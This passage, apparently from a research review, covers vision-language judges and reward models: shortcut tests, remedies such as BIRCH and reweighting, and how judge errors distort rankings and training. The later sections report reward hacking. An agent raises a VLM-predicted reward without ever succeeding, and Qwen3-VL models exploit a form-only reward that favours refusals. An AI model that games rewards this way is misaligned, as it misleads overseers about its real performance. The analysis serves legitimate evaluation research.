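Three inputs give eight combinations to test: all three, the three pairs, each input alone, and none. On the vehicle items, a judge should score 50 percent with every combination except the full set. Most benchmark papers that run such tests hide only the image, which can't show whether a judge needs the query.

Madaan and colleagues recommend swapping an input with one from another item instead of blanking it. Models rarely encounter blank images, so they may react more to the blank than to the missing information. In judging, though, a swap creates a contradiction that the judge can react to, so it makes sense to run both tests. Madaan and colleagues also advise repeating the tests for each type of question.

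Testing an existing model without the image reveals only the shortcuts it has already learned. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose training a text-only model on the benchmark itself. They split the questions into five parts, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested all five. The model never trains on a question before answering it, so any improvement from training must come from patterns that the questions share.

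They did this with Qwen2-7B, a small language model. The table shows its score without images, out of 100, before and after training.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about indoor videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (counting, depth and position) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 |
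| MMMU, multiple choice (college subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The patterns in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench are easy to see once you look for them. More than half of the answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions are "2". When a CV-Bench question asks whether books or something else is closer to the camera, the answer is books in 60 of 64 cases. An ordinary test without images would have missed much of this pattern. Before training, Qwen scored about the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) as on MMStar, but training raised its score by 13.6 points on those questions and by 5.4 on MMStar.

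MMMU shows why the ordinary test is still necessary. Training barely improved Qwen's results on this benchmark, but GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the images, probably because it already knew the subjects. A designer therefore needs a strong general model to find questions that can be answered from knowledge alone, and a trained model to find patterns in the benchmark.

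The same method would work for judges, with the query and both responses as the input and the preferred response as the answer. Li and colleagues did something similar when they trained text-only reward models, and the models' high accuracy is strong evidence that those datasets would make poor tests of image use. The method also takes little compute, as Brown and colleagues needed only 36 minutes on one graphics processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions.

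If designers split a benchmark so that two questions about the same room fall into different parts, a model can learn about the room from one question and use that knowledge on the other. Keeping such questions together lowered a simpler statistical model's score on VSI-Bench from 43.0 to 38.8, though it made little difference for Qwen. Judge benchmarks often use several responses to one image, so their designers should keep all of those responses in the same part.

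### A clean baseline doesn't prove a clean benchmark

A baseline with one input hidden can't detect a shortcut that involves that input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) makes this point about text-only tasks where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In one set of examples, the second sentence describes a crying boy, and the label can be either. But whenever the first sentence mentions a camera, the label is "contradiction". A model given both sentences can use this pattern without understanding either sentence, but a baseline given only the second can't detect it.

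The vehicle items could have the same flaw. If image 1 showed a night scene and image 2 a daytime scene, every baseline with a hidden input would still score 50 percent. But a judge could get all eight items right without locating a vehicle, by learning that "left" goes with "red" in dark pictures and "blue" in bright ones. Photographing both arrangements at both times of day would fix this.

When a baseline finds a clue, a further test can show whether judges use it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) runs such a test on judges that look for the mistake in a record of a model's actions. It moves the clue within the record and leaves the mistake in place, so any change in the verdict must come from moving the clue.

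Multimodal benchmarks can change each input in ways that should not affect the judge's verdict. Cai and colleagues kept the image, query and answer the same and changed only the explanation attached to the answer. Designers can also lengthen a response without adding information, or edit an irrelevant part of the image with the same tool they used to change which answer is correct. Someone has to check that each change really is harmless, and some in MM-JudgeBias were not.

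### Removing items and what it costs

Designers who find a shortcut can rewrite the items or delete them. Deleting the easiest items nearly always makes a benchmark harder, so a lower score doesn't show that the deletion removed the shortcut. Brown and colleagues compare this deletion with deleting the same number of items at random.

Researchers used hand-written rules to remove 54 percent of the questions in VSI-Bench. The score of LLaVA-Video-7B, which they had trained on 10,000 similar questions, then fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random deletion left it at 12.4 on average. On MMMU, where they had found few patterns to remove, deleting 100 questions with an automated version of the method did no better than random deletion.

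The smaller VSI-Bench still has shortcuts, since the model scores 32.0 without the video. Its mix of questions also differs from the original's, because the rules removed 86 percent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2 percent of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released it as a separate test, not as a replacement.

Every method in this section has a similar drawback. Khanbayov and Kurban ended up mostly with charts, diagrams and maps because programs can edit and check those reliably. A judge that reads bar charts well may still misread a photo of a crowded street. Inserted errors are also simpler than real ones, since a real response may get two details wrong, omit a third and hedge on a fourth.

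Balanced items are also unrealistic by design, as in the version of MLLM-as-a-Judge that Zou and colleagues balanced by discarding pairs. A benchmark should therefore include both balanced and ordinary items and report scores for each separately, because a combined score would neither diagnose a judge's faults nor predict its accuracy in use.

### What a benchmark paper should report

Most of the checks above cost little compared with collecting human labels, but readers can't redo them from a single accuracy figure. A paper that introduces a judge benchmark should give at least the following:

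- Accuracy for all eight combinations of inputs, with the number of items and the margin of error. The paper should say whether it blanked or swapped the hidden inputs.
- The score expected from guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* found that a small model kept 83 percent of its accuracy on BLINK without images and 85 percent on MathVerse, which makes the two benchmarks look alike. After subtracting chance from every score, the figures were 27 and 66 percent.
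- The accuracy of a text-only model trained on the benchmark's other items, with all the items about one image kept together.
- The number of items that survived each stage of construction, and the reasons for removing the rest. If the items use edited images, the paper should also give the share of valid edits, the number that people checked, and the minimum share set in advance.
- How often verdicts change after a harmless edit as well as after one that reverses the truth.
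- Separate results for pairs where an obvious feature of the text, such as length or informativeness, points to the right response and pairs where it points to the wrong one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* also reports what mix of items would make two methods swap places, which helps readers see when a ranking is fragile.
- Which models wrote the queries, responses and errors, and whether any of them also appear as judges.

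Designers should also release each judge's verdict on every item under every condition. Readers could then look for shortcuts the designers hadn't thought of, and calculate a judge's accuracy on a mix of items closer to the mix they need to judge.

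## Whether prompting or training makes judges use all three inputs

When a benchmark shows that a judge neglects one of its inputs, testing a remedy can help explain why. If the judge reads the image correctly but still follows the response, making it use its own reading should correct many of its verdicts. The same step should help much less if the judge misreads the image. A judge that has learned shortcuts from its training pairs probably needs different training rather than a different prompt.

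A remedy can also raise accuracy without making the judge use the image more, for instance by helping it spot bad arithmetic. So it matters whether researchers tested the improved judge on data unlike its training data, and whether they measured its use of the image or only its agreement with human labels. Khanbayov and Kurban define use of the image strictly, as the effect that changing the image has on the verdict when the text stays the same.

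### Using the judge's own answer as a reference

The most direct way to make a judge rely on its own reading of the image is to have it answer the query itself, then compare the responses with its answer. This works in the park bench example, where the judge first writes that the picture contains no sign giving the park's name, then uses that answer as a reference to reject the invented inscription.

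Zou and colleagues tried this with eight judges. Overall accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge rose for only three of them, by less than 2 points each. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3 to 31.8 percent on the misleading pairs, where the less informative response was right, but fell from 85.3 to 80.7 percent on the rest. Its overall accuracy fell from 66.5 to 65.1 percent.

The judge's own answer, which serves as the reference, covers only what the query asks, so it often leaves out details that a good response includes. In one pair, a response correctly described where a "No Stop" sign stood, but the judge rejected it as unsupported because the reference didn't mention the sign's position.

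Captions cause the opposite error. Zou and colleagues also had judges write a general description of the image and use it as the reference. The park bench caption left out whether a name was visible, so the judge had nothing to check the inscription against and accepted it. GPT-4o's overall accuracy with captions was 65.8 percent.

These results count against the simplest version of the response-anchoring view, in which the judge only needs a reminder of its own reading of the image. GPT-4o still chose the wrong response in over two-thirds of the misleading pairs when it was given its own answer. Some of its answers were presumably wrong or left out the relevant detail, so the figure doesn't show how often it chose the wrong response despite having read the image correctly.

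Cai and colleagues found something similar when judges scored one answer at a time. Their 14 judges rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers shown alone, but only 29.7 percent when each answer came with a plausible explanation. When a plausible explanation was added, judges accepted 36 to 39 percent of the bare answers they had called "definitely incorrect". They accepted 10 percent when generic filler was added instead, so random variation explains only a small part of the change. Having judges solve the problem first had a limited benefit, which varied between judges.

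A prompt urging caution did too. Justifications also made judges accept more right answers, without clearly changing how well they told right from wrong. If that prompt only made judges stricter, though, they would catch more wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

### Correcting both responses first

Zou and colleagues' own method, BIRCH, builds a reference that covers everything the two responses mention. It has three steps:

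1. The judge checks each response against the image and corrects or removes whatever the image doesn't support. In one example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and adds that the exact model can't be confirmed.
2. It merges the two corrected responses into one reference.
3. It compares the original responses with the reference and picks the better one.

The table shows results on MLLM-as-a-Judge without and then with BIRCH, in percent.

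| Judge | Overall accuracy | More informative response is right | More informative response is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 → 75.8 | 85.3 → 90.1 | 26.3 → 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 → 75.1 | 82.2 → 86.6 | 29.3 → 50.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 → 73.4 | 79.9 → 83.4 | 39.3 → 52.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 65.4 → 71.2 | 80.4 → 82.9 | 33.3 → 46.2 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 → 63.1 | 68.6 → 71.9 | 39.1 → 44.4 |

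About two-thirds of GPT-4o's gain comes from the misleading pairs. On a set where half the pairs were misleading, its accuracy would rise from 55.8 to 67.7 percent. Always choosing the more informative response gets about 68 percent, and four of these five judges now beat that rule too.

GPT-4o's accuracy on the misleading pairs is still below chance, and the best result on them is 52 percent. Gains on VL-RewardBench were smaller, ranging from 2.6 to 5.8 points across the eight judges. BIRCH also takes about twice as long, because the judge has to write the reference before it judges. LLaVA-OneVision's time per pair rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds.

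BIRCH probably works better than the judge's own answer because it gives the judge specific details to check. This fits the idea that judges can get more information from an image than they use in their verdicts, since the same model does much better on the same image when it has to check each claim.

It fails in two ways. In one pair, the correct figure was 5,200 million and a response gave it as 5.2 million. The judge repeated the wrong figure in the reference, so it either misread the image or followed the response while correcting it. In another pair, poor perception can't explain the verdict, because the reference was accurate. The judge still preferred a richer response that didn't mention what filled a balloon over a plainer one that identified it correctly.

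Zou and colleagues measured reliance on the image only for the standard prompt, so it isn't clear how much of BIRCH's gain depends on the image. A model that couldn't see the aeroplane might also soften "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" because the claim is so specific. Running BIRCH with a blank image would show how much this kind of editing achieves.

GPT-5 rated how accurate the references were. Those from Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.4, compared with 3.1 and 3.2 for the original responses. This is encouraging, but GPT-5 is itself a multimodal judge and may have the same weaknesses.

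### Telling the judge to inspect each input

Changing the judge's instructions takes fewer resources. Lee and colleagues tested two prompts on MM-JudgeBias. The first told the judge to verify the query, image and response. The second told it to break the task into criteria, inspect each input in turn and then combine its findings. A third prompt only explained the scoring scale, which shows how much results change when the prompt is reworded for another reason. The table gives the benchmark's overall score, where 1 is perfect.

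| Judge | Original prompt | Scale explained | Told to verify all inputs | Inspects inputs in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with reasoning | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.612 | 0.609 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.647 | 0.631 | 0.600 | 0.653 |

Qwen3-VL gained the most from inspecting the inputs in turn. The overall score averages nine tests, five of which have missing or unrelated inputs. If the whole gain came from those five, Qwen3-VL's Bias-Deviation on them rose by about 0.12 on average. GPT-5 mini improved by half as much, and the more detailed prompt helped it no more than the simple instruction did.

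LLaVA-Critic-7B did worse when told to verify everything and hardly changed with the longer procedure. It is the only one of the three trained specifically as a judge, and that training may have made it less responsive to new instructions.

Unlike most tests of remedies, these scores measure sensitivity to the image. But they don't show whether verdicts became more accurate, since MM-JudgeBias provides no correct verdicts to compare them with. An instruction to verify every input also comes close to telling the judge what the benchmark tests. A judge could follow it by checking that an image is present and on topic, yet still miss a wrong colour or count.

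*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) tested a similar prompt on pairs with human labels. The judge first describes the images, then lists the claims in each response, checks the claims against its description, applies the criteria and gives its scores. The description comes first because models' attention to the image tends to fall as they write more text.

With no training, this prompting raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-30B from 62.4 to 66.2 percent on 500 image-editing pairs, and from 53.4 to 55.1 percent on 500 visual-reasoning pairs. The second gain is eight or nine pairs and could easily be due to chance. Prompts of this kind seem to help capable judges a little, but much less than BIRCH helped GPT-4o.

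### Learning to judge from text alone

Training can raise accuracy much further, even when it involves no images. In *Flex-Judge*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 1,000 evaluations of text-only answers. The text-only judge JudgeLRM generated these evaluations, with the reasoning before the scores. Ko and colleagues kept only evaluations whose scores matched GPT-4o's, and favoured those with longer reasoning.

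The resulting judge scored 48.6 percent on VL-RewardBench, up from 36.3. Its accuracy on the hallucination part, where the image should matter most, rose from 33.1 to 43.4 percent. The test data was very different from the training data, so the judge didn't improve by learning a benchmark's quirks. Writing the reasons first seems to matter a lot, because a version that gave its verdict before its reasons scored only 39.3 percent.

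Still, 48.6 percent is no better than guessing between two responses, though most pairs in VL-RewardBench are ones that small models had misjudged. When trained on more text, the judge got better at judging text and worse at judging with images. Ko and colleagues attribute the decline to the model losing some of its ability to process images.

Another version, trained on 1,000 pairs with images, scored 43.8 percent. This doesn't show that text makes better training data, because those pairs hadn't been checked against GPT-4o's scores.

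Ko and colleagues found that the text-only judge's agreement with labels rose by 12 points after training without images, which is a good reason not to treat an accuracy gain as proof of visual grounding. Learning to compare two responses carefully is useful in itself, and it may also help a judge use the visual information it already extracts.

Park and colleagues tested both this judge and the model it started from on altered responses, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Errors they attribute to response anchoring fell only from 16.4 to 14.1 percent of pairs, while errors they attribute to misperception fell from 14.0 to 9.4 percent. The one-third drop in misperception is odd, because the judge was trained only on text. Reasoning before answering may have helped it read the images, or it may have picked up more clues from the wording of the altered responses.

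### Training on a single wrong detail

Park and colleagues then trained this text-taught judge further, using examples in which the image matters. They took correct responses from an existing set of preference data called MMPR and made both kinds of altered copy from their earlier tests. The judge had to rank all three versions in this order:

correct response > visual error only > visual error and faulty reasoning

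The judge earns a reward for its ranking, provided that its output has the required format:

reward = number of pairs in the right order / 3

A perfect ranking earns 1, a completely reversed one earns 0, and a random one earns 1/2 on average. In the earlier example about counting hats, a judge that never looked at the image could still put the response with the faulty sum last and guess the order of the other two, which would earn

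(1 + 2/3) / 2 = 5/6.

So only the last sixth of the reward depends on telling the correct response from the one with a purely visual error. That may be enough, because the training method, GRPO, reinforces rankings that earn more than their group's average reward. Once the judge reliably ranks the response with the faulty sum last, rewards differ only by whether the judge puts the correct response above the one with the visual error.

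After training on about 3,000 examples, the judge, Perception-Judge, chose the correct response over one with a visual error in 85.7 percent of pairs, up from 76.6 percent. Response-anchoring errors fell from 14.1 to 7.6 percent, and misperception errors fell from 9.4 to 6.7 percent. Anchoring errors fell more, as we would expect if the training mainly taught the judge to use visual information it could already perceive.

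The test questions were new to the judge because Park and colleagues had removed any overlap with the training set. But the wrong responses were altered in the same way as those in training, so the judge might have learned to recognise the style of an altered response. A test without images would show how well it could do by recognising that style alone.

The gains were much smaller on the ordinary responses in MLLM-as-a-Judge. Pairwise accuracy, excluding ties, rose from 62.3 to 64.5 percent. A second judge, based on Qwen3-VL-4B, improved from 66.3 to 69.1 percent.

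Park and colleagues also compared types of training data, using 10,000 examples of each. The first judge's accuracy rose to 64.1 percent with ordinary preference pairs from MMPR, 64.4 percent with pairs containing altered responses, and 64.8 percent with altered responses and the ranking reward. Ordinary preference data was therefore enough to produce most of the improvement on this benchmark. The altered responses may teach the judge to catch a kind of visual error that decides few ordinary comparisons.

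### Giving less weight to pairs the text can settle

Li and colleagues kept the existing training pairs but changed how much each one counts. They trained two copies of a reward model side by side, one with the images and one without. When the text-only copy finds a pair easy, the pair probably contains a shortcut, so the copy with images should learn less from it. Each pair gets the weight

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + loss with the image),

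where the loss is high when a copy gives the preferred response too low a score relative to the other one.

Suppose the copy with images gives the preferred response a 70 percent chance of being better in each of two pairs, which is a loss of 0.36. In the first pair, the text-only copy gives the preferred response a 90 percent chance, so its loss is 0.11 and the pair gets a weight of about 0.23. In the second, the text-only copy gives it a 20 percent chance, so its loss is 1.61 and the weight is about 0.82. The second pair counts more than three times as much as the first. The researchers discard the text-only copy after training, so the finished judge needs no extra computation to run.

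With this weighting, average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1 to 78.5 percent, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4 to 90.2 percent. We would expect this if the judge stopped relying on shortcuts that worked only on its training set. Smaller versions of the model, with about 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data.

This, together with the fall in Shortcut-Failure Degradation mentioned earlier, is the strongest evidence that training can reduce a judge's dependence on text. The evidence is indirect because Li and colleagues didn't edit images to see whether verdicts changed accordingly. The method could also give too much weight to mislabelled pairs. If both copies gave the supposedly preferred response a 20 percent chance because the label was wrong, the pair would get a weight of 0.5, twice that of the easy pair above.

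They also used the reward models to choose among 64 answers from InternVL2-8B. The table compares standard training with reweighted training, and higher scores are better.

| Training data | MM-Vet (general visual skills) | LLaVA-Bench (open-ended questions) | MMHal-V (avoiding hallucinations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | 49.0 → 50.2 | 80.5 → 84.7 | 3.70 → 3.74 |
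| POVID | 46.7 → 47.3 | 69.6 → 73.8 | 3.43 → 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | 39.9 → 44.5 | 73.1 → 79.6 | 3.55 → 3.61 |

In three cases, choosing answers with the standard reward model gave worse results than not choosing, and reweighting fixed the problem in all three. However, GPT-4o graded the answers in all of these tests, so the scores may partly reflect its bias toward responses that look informative.

### Rewarding verdicts that survive a swap

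Kumar and colleagues trained a judge, also called MJ1, to use their five-step prompt. It averaged 77.0 percent on Multimodal RewardBench 2, up from 58.5 for the base model. That was the highest average among the judges they compared, just above Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3. MJ1 uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, so it is far cheaper to run than a flagship model.

Kumar and colleagues first trained the judge on written examples of good judging, then used GRPO. The reward for each verdict was up to 0.2 for its format, 1 for picking the right response and 1 for consistency. To test consistency, they swapped the two responses and relabelled the judge's notes to match. The judge then rewrote only its evaluation and scores, and received the consistency reward if it still preferred the same response in its new position. Before this training, the model picked the first response about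 twice as often as the second. The consistency reward largely removed this bias.

The reward mainly tests whether the position of the responses affects the verdict, although Kumar and colleagues present it as a way to encourage visual grounding. A judge that always picked the longer response would pass every time without looking at an image. Kumar and colleagues concede that a judge could in principle earn the reward with "consistency theater", meaning coherent notes unrelated to the image.

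Their evidence that consistency increases with grounding comes from the untrained model. Its verdicts were most consistent when it was given the real images, less consistent with a blank image, and least consistent with images from other items. Accuracy fell close to chance with either replacement. Repeating this test on the trained judge would show whether training made it depend more or less on the images.

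The training data also closely matched the benchmark. The 70,000 training pairs covered three of the four tasks in Multimodal RewardBench 2 (image generation, image editing and visual reasoning) but not the fourth, documents that mix text and images. MJ1 improved least on that fourth task, from 57.3 to 73.5 percent, and did worse on it than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A 16-point gain on an untrained task is still impressive, although the task has a lot in common with the other three. Kumar and colleagues don't compare MJ1 with a model trained on the same pairs without the five steps or the consistency reward, so ordinary training may account for most of the improvement.

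Rewarding grounding more directly has had mixed results in models that answer questions about video with sound. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) tried six variants of reinforcement learning, and none removed the models' shortcuts between sight and sound. Four variants added a reward for the quality of the model's own description of the video and sound. Of these four, the three tested in full made answers depend more on the image, but the judge that supplied one of the rewards credited visual descriptions about three times as often as descriptions of sound.

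The researchers also considered rewarding a model when its answer changed after they swapped the relevant input and stayed the same after they swapped the other one. But once a model had written its response, its answer depended far more on that text than on the sound or pictures. MJ1 could have a similar problem because it reuses its written notes in the swap test. If the notes misdescribe the image, the judge can still earn the full consistency reward by following them both times.

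## What this means for scores and rewards produced by judges

With prompting and training, judges miss fewer visual errors, but they still miss some. How much harm this does depends on how people use the verdicts. If a judge misses half of every model's errors, a leaderboard based on its scores can still list the models in the right order. The same judge could do more harm if its scores are used to train a model, because the model might learn to make the errors the judge misses.

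### Ranking models

In a hypothetical example, Model X writes fluent, detailed answers and Model Y writes terse ones. The judge misses more of X's errors because errors are harder to spot in fluent answers.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a visual error | 20% | 12% |
| Share of those errors the judge misses | 60% | 20% |
| Answers in which the judge finds an error | 8% | 9.6% |
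| Answers with an error the judge misses | 12% | 2.4% |

The judge finds fewer errors in X's answers than in Y's, so X ranks higher, even though it makes two-thirds more errors. Grading more answers wouldn't correct the ranking, because this bias doesn't average out.

If the judge never rejects a correct answer, then

errors found = error rate × (1 − miss rate).

The judge ranks X and Y correctly whenever it misses the same share of each one's errors. If it missed 60 percent of Y's errors too, it would find errors in 8 percent of X's answers and 4.8 percent of Y's. With the numbers in the table, the judge ranks X above Y once it misses more than 52 percent of X's errors.

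We therefore can't tell from a judge's average miss rate whether to trust its rankings. The miss rates for inserted errors in FOCUS don't show whether judges miss more errors from some models than from others, because one model wrote all the original answers.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) describes a comparison whose outcome depends on the judge. It compares two ways of getting an image that matches a text prompt from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One is to take a single image from a version trained with reinforcement learning. The other is to draw 16 images from the original version and have a vision-language model pick the best.

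For each of 398 prompts, people checked one image from the trained version and one from the original, and they put the trained version ahead by 5.5 percentage points. On the same images, its lead was almost twice as large with a judge built on an object detector, and there was no gap with a vision-language judge. Bhatnagar found that the detector, which resembles the reward used in training, missed more of the original version's correct images. The vision-language judge, which resembles the model that picked the images, accepted more of the original version's incorrect ones.

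Bhatnagar decided on the human check after seeing the automatic results, but people found a similar gap of 6.5 points in a second check with new images. The judged responses here are images, so fluent text can't explain the errors, but as in the invented example, each judge's mistakes favoured one side.

### Selecting outputs

When a judge picks one answer from many, its mistakes matter only if they change which answer it picks. In the invented example, 80 percent of Model X's answers are correct and 12 percent contain an error that the judge misses. If the judge scores those wrong answers the same as correct ones, it will pick a wrong answer about 13 percent of the time (12/92). That is still better than the 20 percent we would expect without a judge.

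The result is very different if the judge scores those wrong answers above correct ones, perhaps because they are more detailed. It then picks a wrong answer whenever the batch contains one. If the errors are independent, the chance of this with N answers is

1 − 0.88^N,

which is 40 percent for 4 answers and 87 percent for 16. Drawing more answers makes the outcome worse.

Khanbayov and Kurban directly tested how well judges select answers by having eight judges score candidate answers to 100 ChartQA questions. Each question had six candidates: one correct answer, four with a wrong value for a bar, and one with faulty logic. The share of questions on which a judge picked an answer with a wrong bar value ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.71 for Llama 3.2 Vision. Picking at random would give 0.67, so Llama did no better than chance.

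The exact rates are uncertain. An appendix to the same paper reports rates of 0.08 to 0.55 for picking any wrong answer, including those with faulty logic. These rates are lower than those for picking visually wrong answers alone, but they should be at least as high, since "any wrong answer" includes the visually wrong ones.

Claude's low rate of picking visually wrong answers also seems to depend on ties. It scored the correct answer above a visually wrong one on only 21 percent of the charts, so on many others it must have given both the same score, with the tie going to the correct answer. Someone using Claude to choose between real answers couldn't count on ties going to the correct one.

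Neither of Khanbayov and Kurban's grounding measures predicted these rates. VisualPRM had a much higher grounding score than Claude but picked visually wrong answers at a rate of 0.42, almost four times Claude's. Across the eight judges, the correlation between grounding score and wrong picks was 0.00 on ChartQA and −0.42 on ScienceQA. The correlation between grounded-error detection rate and wrong picks was +0.60 on ChartQA and −0.66 on ScienceQA, but neither was statistically significant. The positive correlation on ChartQA would mean that judges better at detecting errors picked more wrong answers.

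Eight judges are too few to show that the measures are useless for this purpose. But an auditor can't yet use either one instead of testing selection itself, preferably on the task in question. For example, Llama was the worst judge on ChartQA but never picked a wrong answer on ScienceQA, according to the appendix.

### Filtering training data

Suppose someone keeps only the answers in which the judge finds no error. In the invented example, this keeps 92 percent of Model X's answers and 90.4 percent of Model Y's. Of the answers kept, 13 percent of X's and 2.7 percent of Y's are wrong. X's error rate was less than twice Y's before filtering and is almost five times Y's afterwards.

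The filter has improved both sets, but the judge missed every error that remains. If its verdicts are consistent, running it again would remove few of them. A different judge, or a person, would have a better chance of catching them.

Filters also throw away good data. In tests by Cai and colleagues, judges rejected about a quarter of correct short answers shown without an explanation. If judges mostly reject correct answers about small or cluttered details, the filtered data will contain too few difficult images. Khanbayov and Kurban mention filtering as a use at risk, but they didn't train a model on filtered data, so the size of the effect on a trained model is unknown.

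### Training on a judge's scores

GRPO compares each answer only with others in its group, so a judge does no harm if it overrates every answer by the same amount. But if it overrates fluent false answers in particular, it rewards the model for writing more of them.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a multimodal judge can mislead training. An agent was trained on the Assemble-Nut task using only rewards from a vision-language model that watched its progress and decided whether it had succeeded. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. The simulated environment recorded true success, so this result doesn't depend on a second judge. It covers only one task in which the judge often reported success wrongly, and there was no written answer to mislead the judge.

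In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to give written answers to harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward checked only the form of the output and favoured refusals. As the smallest model's reward rose, the quality of its answers fell by about one point on a ten-point scale, and 42.6 percent of its outputs exploited the reward. The largest model exploited it less often, but 54.9 percent of its outputs were worse than before this training.

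Exploitation was even more common among the outputs whose reward had increased. This suggests that training was adding new failures, since a model that had only kept its old ones would not show this pattern.

A better reward reduced exploitation, but checking for visual evidence did not always help. When the reward also matched keywords from a reference answer, exploitation by the smallest model fell to 25.5 percent. When Yao and colleagues added a keyword check for visual evidence, exploitation rose slightly to 27.7 percent, and from 30.6 to 36.7 percent on ambiguous questions. A model could pass that check by naming objects without using the image properly.

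Yao and colleagues also report that replacing the keyword check with a vision-language judge reduced exploitation. However, they tested the judge on charts and the keyword check on safety questions, so the difference could come from the task rather than the judge. The judge was Qwen3-VL-235B, which they also used to detect exploitation, so errors it tends to miss could have earned a reward and then gone undetected in the evaluation.

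Even an accurate reward may not teach a model to use the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find an unnamed target in an image, rewarding correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from 42.5 to 87.5 percent. When the researchers added a caption that answered the training question, the improvement shrank by almost two-thirds, even with the same images and reward. They also found that long training on real images can weaken a model's use of the image while its benchmark scores stay high.

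A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, lists guessing from language and ignoring the image as a primary form of reward hacking in multimodal models. So there is good evidence that bad rewards can damage multimodal models, and some evidence that a vision-language judge can supply such a reward. But these experiments don't show that a judge's preference for fluent false descriptions makes the trained model produce more of them. Researchers could test that by training copies of one model with judges that have different miss rates, then having people count the visual errors in each copy's answers.

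Khanbayov and Kurban show that the judges they tested would give weak rewards. Averaged over four datasets, the correlation between a judge's score and whether an answer was correct ranged from 0.15 for Llama to 0.45 for VisualPRM. They didn't use these scores to train anything.

### Grading from a reference answer without the image

*Humanity's Sixth Sense*, published in October 2026, grades answers without relying on the grader's ability to interpret images or video. Its 522 tasks test inferences that people can make from an image or video, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. For each task, a person writes a reference answer and a list of points that a correct answer must contain. The grader, Claude Opus 5, receives these with the question and the model's answer, but not the image or video.

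The grader only has to compare two texts, so it can't misread the image. It can still catch a false answer that contradicts the reference, however fluent the answer is, but it can't detect an error in the reference itself. Tasks therefore needed unanimous approval in three independent rounds of review to enter the benchmark, and only 522 of the 3,466 proposed tasks passed.

The reference must also cover everything that matters. The grading rules ignore an extra false detail unless it contradicts a required point, so an answer can pass with a correct conclusion and invented evidence. This happened when GPT-6 Astra answered questions without seeing the images and videos. One question asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and what visible evidence supported that conclusion. GPT-6 Astra answered that a flash flood had created the channel and invented exposed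 roots and broken logs as evidence, which happened to match the required points.

Such passes were rare. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6 percent with the images and videos and 6.6 percent without them. Without them, it passed only 4 tasks on all three attempts. This kind of grading is therefore sound for questions with a single, fairly short answer that people can agree on. It is much less suitable for captions and other open-ended descriptions, because the main fault may be an invented detail and no reference can list everything that is absent from the image.

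*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of grading with expert judgment. Its 756 questions cover laboratory work and use evidence such as photographs and instrument readings. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers using expert-written references, without the images. Two experts re-scored about 20 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's answers, and the average scores in the five categories differed from the automatic ones by −0.59 to +1.39 percentage points.

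This is encouraging, but averages can match while many individual scores differ, just as agreement with people stayed steady in MIST while labels changed. The experts also re-scored only one model's answers, so the check can't show whether the graders treated all eight models equally. In a separate test on 100 questions, giving the models images from other questions lowered their average score from 37.5 to 19.3 percent. A grader that doesn't see an image can therefore still help show whether other models use it.

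### Changing the judge

Re-scoring the same answers with other judges may reveal that a conclusion depends on one judge. *Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of 102 research questions that each involve an image or other non-text evidence. Qwen3-VL-235B answered every question with and without the image. Twelve judges from six model families then graded the answers without seeing the image, using a reference answer and a checklist of intermediate conclusions.

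| What the judges measured | Gain from the image, in points | Judges that found a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 2.9 to 4.9 | 12 of 12 |
| Checklist conclusions stated | 9.5 to 13.8 | 12 of 12 |
| Conclusions stated along with all those they depend on | 7.3 to 16.6 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct final answer and every conclusion | −1.0 to 2.9 | 7 of 12 |

The finding that images help holds on the first three measures whichever judge is used. The size of the benefit is less certain, since the largest estimate on the third measure is more than twice the smallest. On the strictest measure, even the direction of the effect depends on the judge. So few answers passed that one changed verdict could erase a gain.

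Agreement among all twelve judges doesn't make the result statistically secure, because they all graded the same answers and the gain in correct final answers is only three to five questions. If Qwen3-VL-235B had answered differently by chance, all twelve estimates might have moved together.

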